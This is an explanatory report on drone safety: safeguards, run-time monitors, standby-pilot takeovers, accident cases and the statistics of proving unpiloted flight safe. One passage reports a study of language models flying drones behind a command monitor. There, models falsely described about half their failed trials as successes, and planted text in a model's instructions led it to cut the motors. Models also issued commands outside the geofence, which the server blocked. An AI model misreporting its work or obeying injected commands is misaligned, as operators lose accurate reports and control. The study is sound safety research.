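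Flight termination can stop a runaway drone, which its software keeps in the air after the operator has lost control. Afman and colleagues built a device that cuts off part of each propeller, so the drone has to come down but keeps a little lift. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones that combined termination with a geofence. If the aircraft crosses the fence, the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. The safety of termination depends on what is below the drone. Afman and colleagues suggest a kill switch for a drone over empty fields, but wings that let it glide clear for a drone over a crowd.

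**Detect and avoid** is the only one of these safeguards that directly protects other aircraft. Which aircraft it misses depends on the sensor. A receiver for broadcast positions, for example, misses every aircraft that doesn't broadcast. Detection also has to work at long range. If the levee drone is 60 metres up and descends at 5 m/s, it needs 12 seconds to land. A crop duster at 60 m/s covers 720 metres in that time, so if detection takes one second, the drone has to detect it from 780 metres away. Descending may also be the wrong response, because crop dusters fly low.

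A parachute or termination device with its own battery and trigger still works after the drone's main battery dies or its flight computer freezes, when the pilot can do almost nothing. Engineered safeguards therefore handle motor, battery and computer failures better than a standby pilot, and there is a good case for requiring them even when a pilot is present. The pilot is better at noticing a crowd under the route or the sound of an engine.

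Safeguards can also conflict. If a crop duster approaches while the drone is near its geofence, the avoidance system may steer the drone across the fence, and crossing it may trigger the termination device. ASTM requires a design with several safety monitors to include an arbitrator that chooses between their recommendations. It suggests giving priority to the backup with the lowest-risk outcome, which here probably means letting the drone cross the fence over an empty field. The designer has to decide the priority before the flight for every pair of safeguards that could conflict.

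### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16s. It is designed to stop fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. They sometimes do this because they lose their bearings, fixate on a target or faint in a hard turn. The system combines satellite positioning with digital terrain maps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When a collision is imminent, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then gives control back.

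An appendix to ASTM's standard uses this type of system as an example, with the pilot as the "unassured function". ASTM explains in a footnote that a licence is evidence of ability, but that people can fail in ways the licence doesn't fully address. The F-16's pilot keeps an override, according to Defence Blog.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure during test flights that ended in 2010. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system was still in service in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed technicians maintaining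 it.

The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The 98% figure is the developer's estimate for its own system. Counting rescues can't confirm it, because the count leaves out any crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't.

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor and a simple backup can protect people from a controller that nobody can fully verify. This supports adding such systems to drones, but it is much weaker evidence for removing the pilot, because every F-16 still has a pilot who handles everything other than avoiding the ground. Auto GCAS also had an easier problem than a drone system would, since mountains stay where the map shows them and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A drone would also have to avoid obstacles that aren't on the map, such as helicopters and newly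 erected cranes.

### Controllers that learn

Run-time assurance matters most for controllers that use machine learning, because conventional certification suits them poorly. Engineers can trace each line of ordinary aviation software to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. A neural network has millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement like "stay 30 metres from people". The network may perform well on data like its training examples but badly on something new. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that neither testing nor verification before deployment can guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated, and recommends Simplex-style protection for the remaining risk.

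Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give different answers to the same question. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, used one to interpret clues during searches for missing people. They told it that a lost cyclist had been riding a red bike and asked whether a damaged blue and black bike was relevant. It answered yes one time and no another. Their system therefore checks the model's decisions and refers some, such as whether to enter prohibited airspace, to a person.

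*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports the most direct test of a monitor around a language model. The models flew drones by issuing commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A conventional autopilot kept the aircraft stable, and a server checked every command against fixed limits before passing it on. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, nearly all in simulation, using flight records instead of the models' own reports.

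In 110 of these trials, the researchers told a model to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, and the server rejected it every time. When the researchers gave models the same mission through different software without a geofence, the drone left its permitted area in 9 of 30 trials.

Another safeguard that failed required the model to return a one-time code before the server would carry out a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors. The researchers planted text in the model's instructions telling it to cut the motors. One model returned the code and cut them in all ten trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground each time. The code gave no protection because the model that had to return it was the component under attack. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation has to come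 through a channel that the model can neither read nor write to, such as a button that the operator presses.

The models' messages also described 62 of 124 failed trials as successes. A fire chief who relied on these messages would have been wrong about half the failures, so an alert to the chief should come from the flight records. The models typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per step. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 9 to 47 metres in that time, so a language model is too slow to do the monitor's job in the stopping example.

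These results support the use of monitors, but the system tested is well short of certifiable. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran all the tests themselves, and found defects in their own safety checks. Their geofence was two-dimensional and did not check commands that reached the drone by another route. They had not developed the server to the assurance level ASTM requires. The server mostly refuses bad commands instead of switching to a backup, so it can leave a drone hovering with no instructions. All the real flights took place in netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a kill switch.

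Regulators are also moving cautiously on AI. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the first aviation standard for AI was still a draft in November 2026 and covers only systems that stop learning before they enter service. In its draft guidance, EASA treats a large language model as a bought-in component and accepts it only where its failure would reduce safety slightly, if at all. An operator would therefore have to base its safety argument on the monitor and the means of stopping the drone, not on the model's abilities.

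The levee inspection follows a fixed route, so the simplest answer is to do without a language model. An ordinary script passed all eight missions it flew on one autopilot, and it was faster than the models and kept exact timing. Models were useful when the task wasn't fixed in advance, such as finding the nearest hospital on a map, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials of that kind.

A monitor avoids the certification problem only if it can measure the danger simply. Distance to a boundary, height and speed are easy to measure, but the only practical way to check that a patch of grass is free of people may be another neural network. A monitor can also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most existing monitors check for immediate hazards such as collisions but don't check whether the vehicle can still complete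 its task. A drone could stay within every limit while flying downwind until it had too little battery to return.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A monitor can protect against failures whose causes nobody foresaw, because it detects dangerous outcomes whatever their cause. A geofence, for example, stops a drone that strays because of a software bug, a hacker or a typing mistake, even if the designer never imagined that particular cause. The usual objection, that a monitor protects only against dangers somebody thought of, is partly right, since designers must still list the outcomes to prevent, but that list is much shorter than the list of possible causes.

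The objection is right about outcomes that aren't on the list. The volunteers filling sandbags are inside the geofence, and the drone is flying at the correct height and speed, so no monitor reacts. Proving the monitor's software correct wouldn't help. Rushby observes in *Reliability of Monitored Systems* that software is correct only relative to a specification, which may itself be flawed.

Engineers have tried to detect unlisted hazards by looking for strange behaviour in the drone. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, ran more than 5,000 simulated flights designed to challenge a drone's obstacle avoidance, then built a monitor that looks for erratic or contradictory steering decisions. It recognised erratic behaviour well, and on average gave its first warning about 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. But in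 11% to 36% of the unsafe situations, depending on the data set, the drone had shown no significant sign of uncertainty. Between 26% and 50% of the erratic decisions led to nothing unsafe, so a backup that reacted to all of them would interrupt many harmless flights. This kind of monitor can supplement a list of hazards but can't replace it. It also wouldn't have helped the volunteers, since a drone passing over them on its planned route behaves normally.

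Limiting the flight to conditions that the list covers is more reliable. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, note that a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for. The department could close the levee path during flights, which would remove the hazard to the volunteers without new software. It would then need a way to know that the path is still closed, and a person to cancel the flight if it isn't. How much the department has to restrict depends on the operation.

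The department can also test its list while the firefighter is still at the mat. Each time the firefighter intervenes, the department can check whether any of the monitors would have acted. If the firefighter lands the drone because of the volunteers and no monitor would have acted, the list is missing a hazard. Over several hundred flights, the department would probably find the common missing hazards this way. It would be unlikely to find a hazard that turns up once in 10,000 flights, but the firefighter might not notice that one either.

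## Does a standby pilot prevent accidents?

People who want to keep the standby pilot and those who want to replace the pilot disagree first about whether someone who has waited through hundreds of uneventful flights can take over a failing drone in time. Trying to take over may also make things worse. Experiments, accident investigations and simple arithmetic settle part of this dispute.

### Five steps in a rescue

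To rescue a drone, the pilot has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, take control and get the drone out of danger. The drone keeps flying in the meantime. The table gives illustrative times for a drone flying at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour).

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2.0 s | 40 m |
| Understand | 1.5 s | 30 m |
| Decide | 1.0 s | 20 m |
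| Take control | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Recover, by turning or climbing away | 1.5 s | 30 m |
| Total | 6.5 s | 130 m |

If the drone veers towards a power line 100 metres away, this pilot will lose it even without making a mistake. Braking instead of turning doesn't help, because the drone covers 100 metres before the brakes take effect and another 40 metres while it slows down. But if the levee drone flies at 5 metres per second to take sharp photographs, it covers only 33 metres in the same 6.5 seconds.

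An alarm shortens the first step. For drivers of partly automated cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.7 seconds between the car's request to take over and the driver's first action. If a drone pilot could match that, the total would fall from 6.5 to about 4.2 seconds, or 84 metres of flight. But the alarm has to come early enough. In the road tests, the two cars gave the driver roughly half a second's warning when they were about to drift out of their lane, which is too short for any amount of training to have helped much.

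A rescue can also fail at any of its five steps. Even if the pilot gets each step right nine times in ten, given that the previous ones went well, the whole rescue succeeds only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and the drone is lost in the other 41% of cases.

### Experiments on watching and waiting

Research on the first step began in 1943, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why aircrews were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a simulated display for rare signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, which reviews this research, reports that their detection accuracy fell markedly within the first half hour and that later experiments have found the same decline many times. A twenty-minute levee flight is shorter than that,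 but a pilot who watches six in a morning will exceed half an hour unless they take proper breaks.

A recent experiment found a milder effect. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers watch a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers had to judge whether the change followed a rule. They responded more slowly after longer waits, but were right about 90% of the time however long the wait. They blinked more often as the session went on, but their responses did not become slower.

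The slowing was also small. The researchers estimated that each extra second of waiting added about 0.003 seconds to the response, so people responded roughly a quarter of a second later after the longest wait than after the shortest. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 5 metres in that time. This result is not reassuring, however, because the researchers left out the trials in which people gave no answer, about 10% of the total. In some of those trials, the volunteer may have stopped paying attention, and a missed event is the worst case for a standby pilot. The longest wait was also a minute and a half, whereas the levee pilot may wait for months.

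Two other experiments come closer to the work of a drone operator. For *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025), researchers in Beijing asked 20 students to keep a crosshair on a target by hand while automation handled alarms, radio settings and fuel pumps. In some of the six-minute trials, one or more of these functions failed for 60 seconds at a time, and the students had to take them over while still tracking the target. Failures raised their workload, lowered their trust in the automation and worsened their performance, although the harm sometimes levelled off as the failures became more severe.

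The students had practised all the tasks by hand for at least half an hour that day, and they knew that failures were likely. Most standby pilots have neither advantage. But the students had a continuous manual task, which the pilot at the levee does not. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a busy pilot who looks after several drones than about one who watches a single drone.

In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), participants watched an autonomous drone system while the experimenters disturbed it, and they could trigger an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance affected whether people intervened but made no notable difference to how quickly they reacted. The researchers infer that each person has an unspoken risk threshold and intervenes once the drone seems to cross it.

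If that is right, drills that speed up a pilot's reactions would not fix an important weakness. A drone that wobbles violently crosses the threshold at once, but one that drifts slowly towards a power line may look fine until it is too close. The department could help by setting the threshold beforehand, for example by telling the pilot to land whenever the drone is more than five metres off its route.

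Experimenters often give people more time than a flight would. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility, participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. A sound signalled when to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. At 20 metres per second, a real drone would cover 340 metres in those 17 seconds. The design suits a study of blame, but doing well in it does not show that a person could save a drone.

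None of these experiments measures how often a qualified standby pilot saves a real drone after a long wait. But they suggest that most of the difficulty is in noticing and understanding the problem, since people can press a button quickly once they know they should.

### Rare takeovers and lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can leave people worse at taking over from it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but most of her argument applies to drones.

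Designers automate a task because they think machines do it more reliably than people. They then ask a person to watch the machine and take over in the situations they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The person also loses the manual skill to handle these situations, because the automation leaves little chance to practise.

Suppose the fire department makes 400 flights a year and a pilot has to take over in one of every 100. Four pilots who share the work equally would each take over once a year. If a software update makes takeovers ten times rarer, each pilot would take over once in ten years. The update makes the flights safer, but each takeover is less likely to succeed because the pilots get less practice.

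Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A drone with a weakening motor may stay level because the autopilot sends that motor more power. The pilot sees a steady drone until the autopilot has no more power to send, and then has to take over an aircraft that is already close to falling.

The department can replace some of the lost practice by having its pilots fly by hand over an empty field each month and rehearse bad handovers in a simulator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. The cost of a standby pilot therefore includes training as well as the pilot's time at the mat.

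### The crash near Nogales

One of the best-documented failures of a human backup happened under a COA. At about 3:50 a.m. on April 25, 2006, a Predator B patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed northwest of Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. The drone had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh 10,000 pounds. Nobody was hurt. The sequence of events comes from *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

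The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from the first, and a border agent worked the camera from the second. A lever on the first console opened or closed the engine's fuel valve. The matching lever on the second console adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle. If the pilot switched control of the drone to the second console, that lever would control the fuel valve instead, and its middle position would close the valve.

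That night the first console froze, and the pilot switched to the second. The checklist for switching included matching the levers on the two consoles first, but he skipped it because he was in a hurry, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation. Changing consoles without matching the levers cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The second console was not showing engine data, and the system used a single warning tone for every kind of fault. He shut down the ground data link so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb and fly a set course. Without an engine it could not climb, and it sank until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal. Nobody could reconnect to it. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart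 the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

In terms of the five steps, the pilot noticed the frozen console and chose a reasonable response, but he took control incorrectly and then misunderstood the emergency this created. He had 3,571 flight hours, but only 27 were on the Predator B, and the older model he knew better did not have the lever. He had started his shift at 3 a.m. and switched consoles soon afterwards, so a long watch does not explain the mistake.

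The case is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because this pilot was already at the controls and did not have to take over from an autopilot after a long wait. But it does test whether a pilot can substitute for evidence about the aircraft. Werfelman reports that the border agency could not certify the drone as airworthy, and that the FAA temporarily waived the requirement, partly for national security. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff restarted them and carried on without finding the cause. The NTSB warned that relying on backups to handle repeated failures reduces the margin of safety. Having a pilot who can rescue the system may therefore encourage an organisation to keep flying with a fault it should have fixed.

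Supporters of the standby pilot can also cite this crash. The agency had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. The pilot phoned him, and by the time he arrived and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, the drone was too low to recover. A second person in the room might well have saved it. The NTSB asked the agency to have a backup pilot readily available, "or another person who can provide an equivalent level of safety". It also asked for a redesign that would make accidental engine shutdowns impossible, which would have prevented this crash regardless of who was in the room.

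### A kill switch that did nothing

Even a quick and correct decision is useless if the pilot's controls don't work. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a loss of control at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on July 4, 2019. A pilot was demonstrating the Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram electric prototype, to about 200 guests. Just over a minute after take-off, the aircraft levelled off in the middle of a turn without his command, and he realised at once that he had lost control. He told the colleague beside him, who was in charge of the kill switch. The colleague tried the switch, but it had no effect.

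The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. After about four and a half minutes the battery ran out and the aircraft fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody. The pilot was flying by hand, so the accident is not evidence about waiting or vigilance. He did the first three steps well and had minutes to spare, but he had no way to carry out the fourth.

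The kill switch was only partly independent of the flight controls. It had its own battery and used a different radio frequency, but the airborne parts of both systems sat in the same box, and the AAIB found poor workmanship in both. To trigger the switch, the colleague had to type a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from its cable. The link was one-way, so nobody could tell whether it was still connected without trying to use it. The crew had tested the switch successfully before the flight, but this showed only that it worked on the ground then.

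The switch had another flaw. It needed both power and a command to cut the motors, so they kept running if either was missing. A designer can reverse this by having the ground station send a continuous signal and the aircraft stop its motors when the signal disappears. A broken switch then ends the flight, but a moment of radio interference also makes a working aircraft fall.

People who are present during an automatic flight can also fail to prevent an accident. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, describes a test of new software that let a drone track and follow things by itself. A remote pilot, a second operator and an observer were assigned to the flight. The software commanded more thrust than level flight needed, the operator lost control, and the drone came down on two empty parked aeroplanes. We can't tell from this case how many similar faults other crews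 have caught.

### Takeovers at Notre Dame

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame who build search-and-rescue drones describe their own pilot takeovers in *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024). In one, the pilot switched the drone to a semi-manual mode, in which the autopilot helps keep the drone level but the throttle stick controls the motors' power. The stick was down at the time, and the drone wobbled and landed hard.

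The flight controller would not arm the motors unless the throttle stick was at the bottom, but a pilot who takes over in the air needs it in the middle. Pilots therefore had to move the stick during every take-off in case they needed to take over. They nearly always remembered, but often left it slightly off centre, particularly when several drones were taking off at once. In spring 2023 a drone crossed a geofence for which the pilot had set no response and changed to the semi-manual mode. With the throttle a little above the middle, it climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot also lost track of where the drone was going and acted too late.

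Chambers and colleagues call it shortsighted to blame the pilot for both incidents. They instead changed the software so that the drone could take off with the stick in the middle, which removed a task that pilots had kept getting wrong. They also added a warning for a badly placed stick.

To find similar traps, the researchers generated combinations of flight modes, stick positions, winds and geofence settings, and ran 700 of them in simulation with software acting as the pilot. They then chose 29 for a person with a real controller to repeat on simulated drones, and 19 of those went wrong. The results show that a takeover can fail in many ways even when the pilot follows the instructions. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary takeovers, because the researchers had deliberately looked for trouble.

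In three of the tests, a pilot pressed the kill switch. In one, the drone landed immediately, as intended. In another, it flew home. In the third, the autopilot kept issuing its own commands despite the pilot's, and the two sets of commands conflicted until the drone crashed. The researchers compare this with the pilots' struggle against the automation in the 737 MAX accidents. Another test showed that the pilot could flip a switch on the controller that made the drone stop responding to it altogether.

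These faults would be hard to find by checking whether a pilot is present and qualified. A department that relies on a standby pilot needs to test the handover in every mode the drone can enter, with the control sticks where a waiting pilot would leave them.

### Rescues on record

Standby pilots can prevent crashes. On August 3, 2023, a Notre Dame drone was flying home with a wrong altitude reading, headed for a point dangerously close to the ground. The pilot immediately took control and prevented a crash. A monitor that used the same altitude reading would not have detected the danger, but the pilot could judge the height without it.

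*Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) describes another rescue. An autonomous drone had radio interference soon after take-off, but the pilot ignored it. A few minutes later the drone changed modes for no apparent reason and climbed rapidly. The pilot took over, fought severe oscillations and landed it by hand. The two research teams share members, and this may be the same flight as the 734-foot climb, so counting the two reports as separate cases would be unwise.

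After the first pilot rescued the drone, the team grounded it for repairs. A few days later another pilot flew it unrepaired, the interference returned, and the drone crashed. The rescue had prevented one accident, but the organisation let the same fault cause another. A rescue prevents accidents in the long run only if someone finds out why it was necessary.

A third rescue involved almost the same mistake as the one near Nogales. In July 2004 the crew of a Coast Guard drone switched operating positions and accidentally cut off the fuel. They restarted the engine in flight, according to the NTSB. This shows that a crew could recover from the mistake, but a handover had caused it, so it would be odd to credit the standby arrangement with a full success.

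Three or four rescues is a small number, but rescues are much harder to find than crashes. Investigators examine a crash near a house, while a rescue usually ends with an ordinary landing and perhaps a line in a logbook. The August 2023 rescue is public because a team member posted it on a list of software problems. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) includes a recommendation that the FAA require drone operators to report within 30 days every malfunction that affects safety. These reports would include faults that a pilot caught in time.

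The same bias affects a statistic that people use against pilots. Chambers and colleagues cite studies that attribute 65% to 85% of reported accidents involving drones and similar systems to human error. People take part in nearly all of these operations, so they have many chances to make mistakes. The figure also leaves out the accidents they prevented, so it can't show whether drones would crash less often without people involved.

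### When a standby pilot helps

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let f be the rate of failures that would cause an accident if nobody intervened, q the chance that the pilot rescues the drone from such a failure, and m the rate of accidents that the pilot causes by intervening. Without a pilot, the accident rate is f. With one, it is

f × (1 − q) + m

The first part is the number of failures that the pilot doesn't correct, and the second is the number of new accidents. The pilot therefore reduces the accident rate only if f × q is greater than m.

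The table uses illustrative numbers, with q = 0.6 and m = 0.00001 per flight hour. That value of m could arise if the pilot takes over needlessly once every 100 flight hours and one in 1,000 of those takeovers ends in an accident.

| Failures per hour (f) | Accidents per hour without pilot | Accidents per hour with pilot | Effect of pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00041 | 59% fewer |
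| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 50% fewer |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000014 | 40% more |

An equally skilled pilot prevents more than half the accidents on an unreliable drone but adds to them on a very reliable one. Pilots prevent as many accidents as they cause when f equals m divided by q, which here is about one failure in 60,000 flight hours. By this test, a department whose drone fails more often than that should keep its pilot.

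If Bainbridge is right, q will fall below 0.6 as the drone improves. If lack of practice cuts it to 0.1, the pilot becomes a net danger sooner, once the drone fails less than once in 10,000 hours. A better-designed takeover would make the pilot less dangerous. Suppose the pilot gets a tested "hold" or "land" button instead of control sticks, and m falls tenfold to 0.000001. If q stays at 0.6, the pilot on the very reliable drone now halves the accident rate instead of raising it by 40%. q might fall a little, since a button can't do everything that sticks can, but the change may still be worthwhile.

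The formula also gives a rough cost per accident prevented. On the drone that fails once in 1,000 hours, the pilot prevents one accident in about 1,700 hours, which comes to about $68,000 at $40 an hour for staff time. On the drone that fails once in 10,000 hours, the cost rises to $800,000. Either amount might be well spent if the accident would have killed someone, and wasted if it would only have broken a $5,000 quadcopter.

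The main weakness of counting accidents is that it treats them all as equal. The chance of a rescue also varies with the hazard. The next table divides the levee drone's failures into three kinds, again with illustrative numbers.

| Hazard | Accidents per hour without pilot | Chance of rescue | Accidents prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong altitude or route | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| Motor or battery failure | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
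| Collision with an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |

When m is 0.00001, this pilot prevents eight times as many accidents as they cause, nearly all by catching altitude and route errors. If the department buys a second altitude sensor and a monitor that catch those errors just as well, the pilot prevents only the rare collisions. The pilot then causes 20 accidents for every one they prevent, so under the simple test the department should stop using a standby pilot.

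But when a needless takeover ends in an accident, it usually just breaks a drone, whereas a collision with a crop duster may kill its pilot. If the department counts one collision as seriously as 1,000 broken drones, preventing 0.0000005 collisions an hour is worth as much as preventing 0.0005 broken drones an hour, which is 50 times the harm that the takeovers do. In that case the firefighter should stay, mainly as a lookout with a button that lands the drone. The firefighter would no longer need to fly by hand, so the department could reduce the risk further by removing the control sticks.

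## How much evidence would show that flight without the pilot is safe?

A department that wants to fly its drone without a standby pilot needs to know how often the drone would crash if nobody could intervene. It cannot read this directly from its flight records, because a pilot was standing by on every flight. Even if the pilots had never intervened, the department would need to fly far more hours than it does to estimate the crash rate.

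### The rule of three

Under the rule of three, a drone that has flown n hours without an accident has an accident rate below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. If the chance of an accident in each hour is p, the chance of flying n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a drone with a higher accident rate would have less than a 5% chance of flying n hours without an accident.

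Showing that the accident rate is below one per million flight hours takes about three million hours without an accident. The fire department's 400 flights a year add up to 133 hours, so it would need about 22,500 years. A single accident during that time would raise the number of hours needed to about 4.7 million.

Regulators make the rule practical by applying it to an event more common than a fatal accident. In EASA's *Means of Compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* (2022), the event is a loss of control, which may happen at most once in 1,000 hours at the medium risk level. The manufacturer therefore has to fly 3,000 hours without one. Some people still considered this a lot, and the Polish aviation authority calculated that it would take 375 days at eight hours a day, according to EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*, which collects comments on the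 draft.

UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* sets 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 flight hours for the four lowest of six risk levels. The same tenfold increase per level would give 300,000 and 3 million hours for the top two. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) describes the method as infeasible at those two levels.

### What the rule assumes

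The arithmetic assumes that each hour of flight is an independent test. EASA bases its 3,000 hours on this assumption and does not ask applicants to show that it holds. But 10,000 hours over the same levee in calm weather mostly repeat one test, and the flights of the two Amazon drones that hit the same crane were hardly independent either. An assessor who doubts the assumption can use the methods in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which allow for one test's outcome affecting the next.

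The conditions must stay the same too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that, even for a self-driving car that stays in one city, evidence from autumn and winter may not represent spring and summer. At the levee, a winter of clean flights is weak evidence that flying without the pilot is safe in the months when crop dusters are spraying.

The software must also stay the same, which is the hardest condition for a modern drone to meet.

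### What a standby pilot hides

Flights with a standby pilot test the drone and the pilot together, so a clean record puts an upper limit only on their combined accident rate. That rate is f × (1 − q) plus the rate of any accidents the pilot causes, where f is the accident rate for the drone alone and q is the pilot's chance of a rescue. To get a limit on f, the department has to divide the limit on the combined rate by 1 − q.

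If a drone with a standby pilot flies 100,000 hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident that their combined accident rate is below about one in 33,000 hours. If the pilot prevents 60% of the accidents the drone would otherwise have, the drone alone could have one as often as every 13,000 hours. If the pilot prevents 99%, it could have one every 330 hours. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that the drone is safe alone when the pilot is better, and the department doesn't know what share of accidents the pilot prevents.

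European and British regulators partly recognise this. EASA notes that pilots of different ability may get different results in the same test programme, and tells manufacturers to assume that operators will use pilots with limited experience. The UK authority lets an operator rely on a manufacturer's test hours only if the test crews followed the procedures and training in the operator's own authorisation. By that logic, hours flown with a standby pilot should not count in full towards an operation without one.

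The most direct remedy is to fly without the pilot where a crash would hurt nobody. The UK authority already has a scheme for extending approval in stages, though it isn't specifically for removing pilots. An operator might start over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre, fly 3,000 hours without losing control, and then get permission for areas with up to 5,000. It must show that the busier area brings no new hazards, or address any new ones through testing or analysis. That condition matters here because flights over an empty field don't test the hazards of flying near people, such as volunteers filling sandbags.

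### Logging and replaying interventions

A department that keeps its pilot can still learn about the drone by itself by logging and replaying the pilot's interventions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out the steps for a self-driving car whose safety monitor can override the driving software. Adapted to a pilot, they would be:

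1. Record the drone's position, speed, sensor readings and software version throughout the flight.
2. Mark the moment when the pilot takes over, and the reason.
3. Load the recording into a simulator, start just before the takeover, and let the drone's software continue without the pilot.
4. Note whether the simulated drone crashes.

Recording the flights is the easy part, because PX4, the open-source autopilot that Khatiri and colleagues tested, already logs its sensor data, motor commands and planned route.

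The replay is necessary because a safe landing after a takeover doesn't show that the drone was in danger; the pilot may just have been nervous. One replay is not enough, because Khatiri and colleagues found that the same simulated flight could pass on one run and fail on the next, due to randomness in the sensors, software and simulator. The department could replay each case 100 times and, if 40 of the runs crash, count the intervention as 0.4 of a crash.

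A simulator also includes only what people have entered into it. NTSB Reports (2026) reproduces an investigation of the Pelican Cargo, an autonomous aircraft whose wing hit a tree during descent. The operator had missed a tree about 15 feet taller than its neighbours and so had entered the wrong obstacle height. If a pilot had aborted that landing, a replay using the same obstacle data would have shown a safe touchdown, and the operator would have classed the intervention as unnecessary.

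Salako and Muhammad accept that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not settle the matter. They also show that recording a failure without its type can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A logbook entry reading "pilot took over" is therefore not enough. The department needs to separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones, and to look for moments when the pilot should have acted and didn't.

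Pilots also prevent problems in ways that don't look like interventions and that no flight recorder will capture, such as cancelling a flight because of fog or asking a dog walker to wait. The log should include these decisions too.

Near-misses add data, because a drone passes too close to a power line more often than it hits one. They are useful for spotting changes, such as a jump after a new sensor is installed. Estimating an accident rate from them is harder, because it requires knowing what share of near-misses would become accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns of similar risks in basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the trend in human takeovers. Takeovers may fall because the car has improved or because its driver has become less watchful.

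### A worked example

Suppose a group of departments flies 100,000 hours with standby pilots and has no accidents. The pilots intervene 12 times, and three of those flights crash when replayed without the pilot.

The best estimate of the crash rate for the drone alone is 3 in 100,000 hours, or one in 33,000. Because this estimate rests on only three events, its 95% upper limit is 7.75 in 100,000 hours (one in 13,000) and the corresponding lower limit is 0.82 (one in 122,000). The rule of three happens to give the same figure of 3 in 100,000 hours for the flights as they happened, but as an upper limit on the crash rate with a pilot rather than a best estimate.

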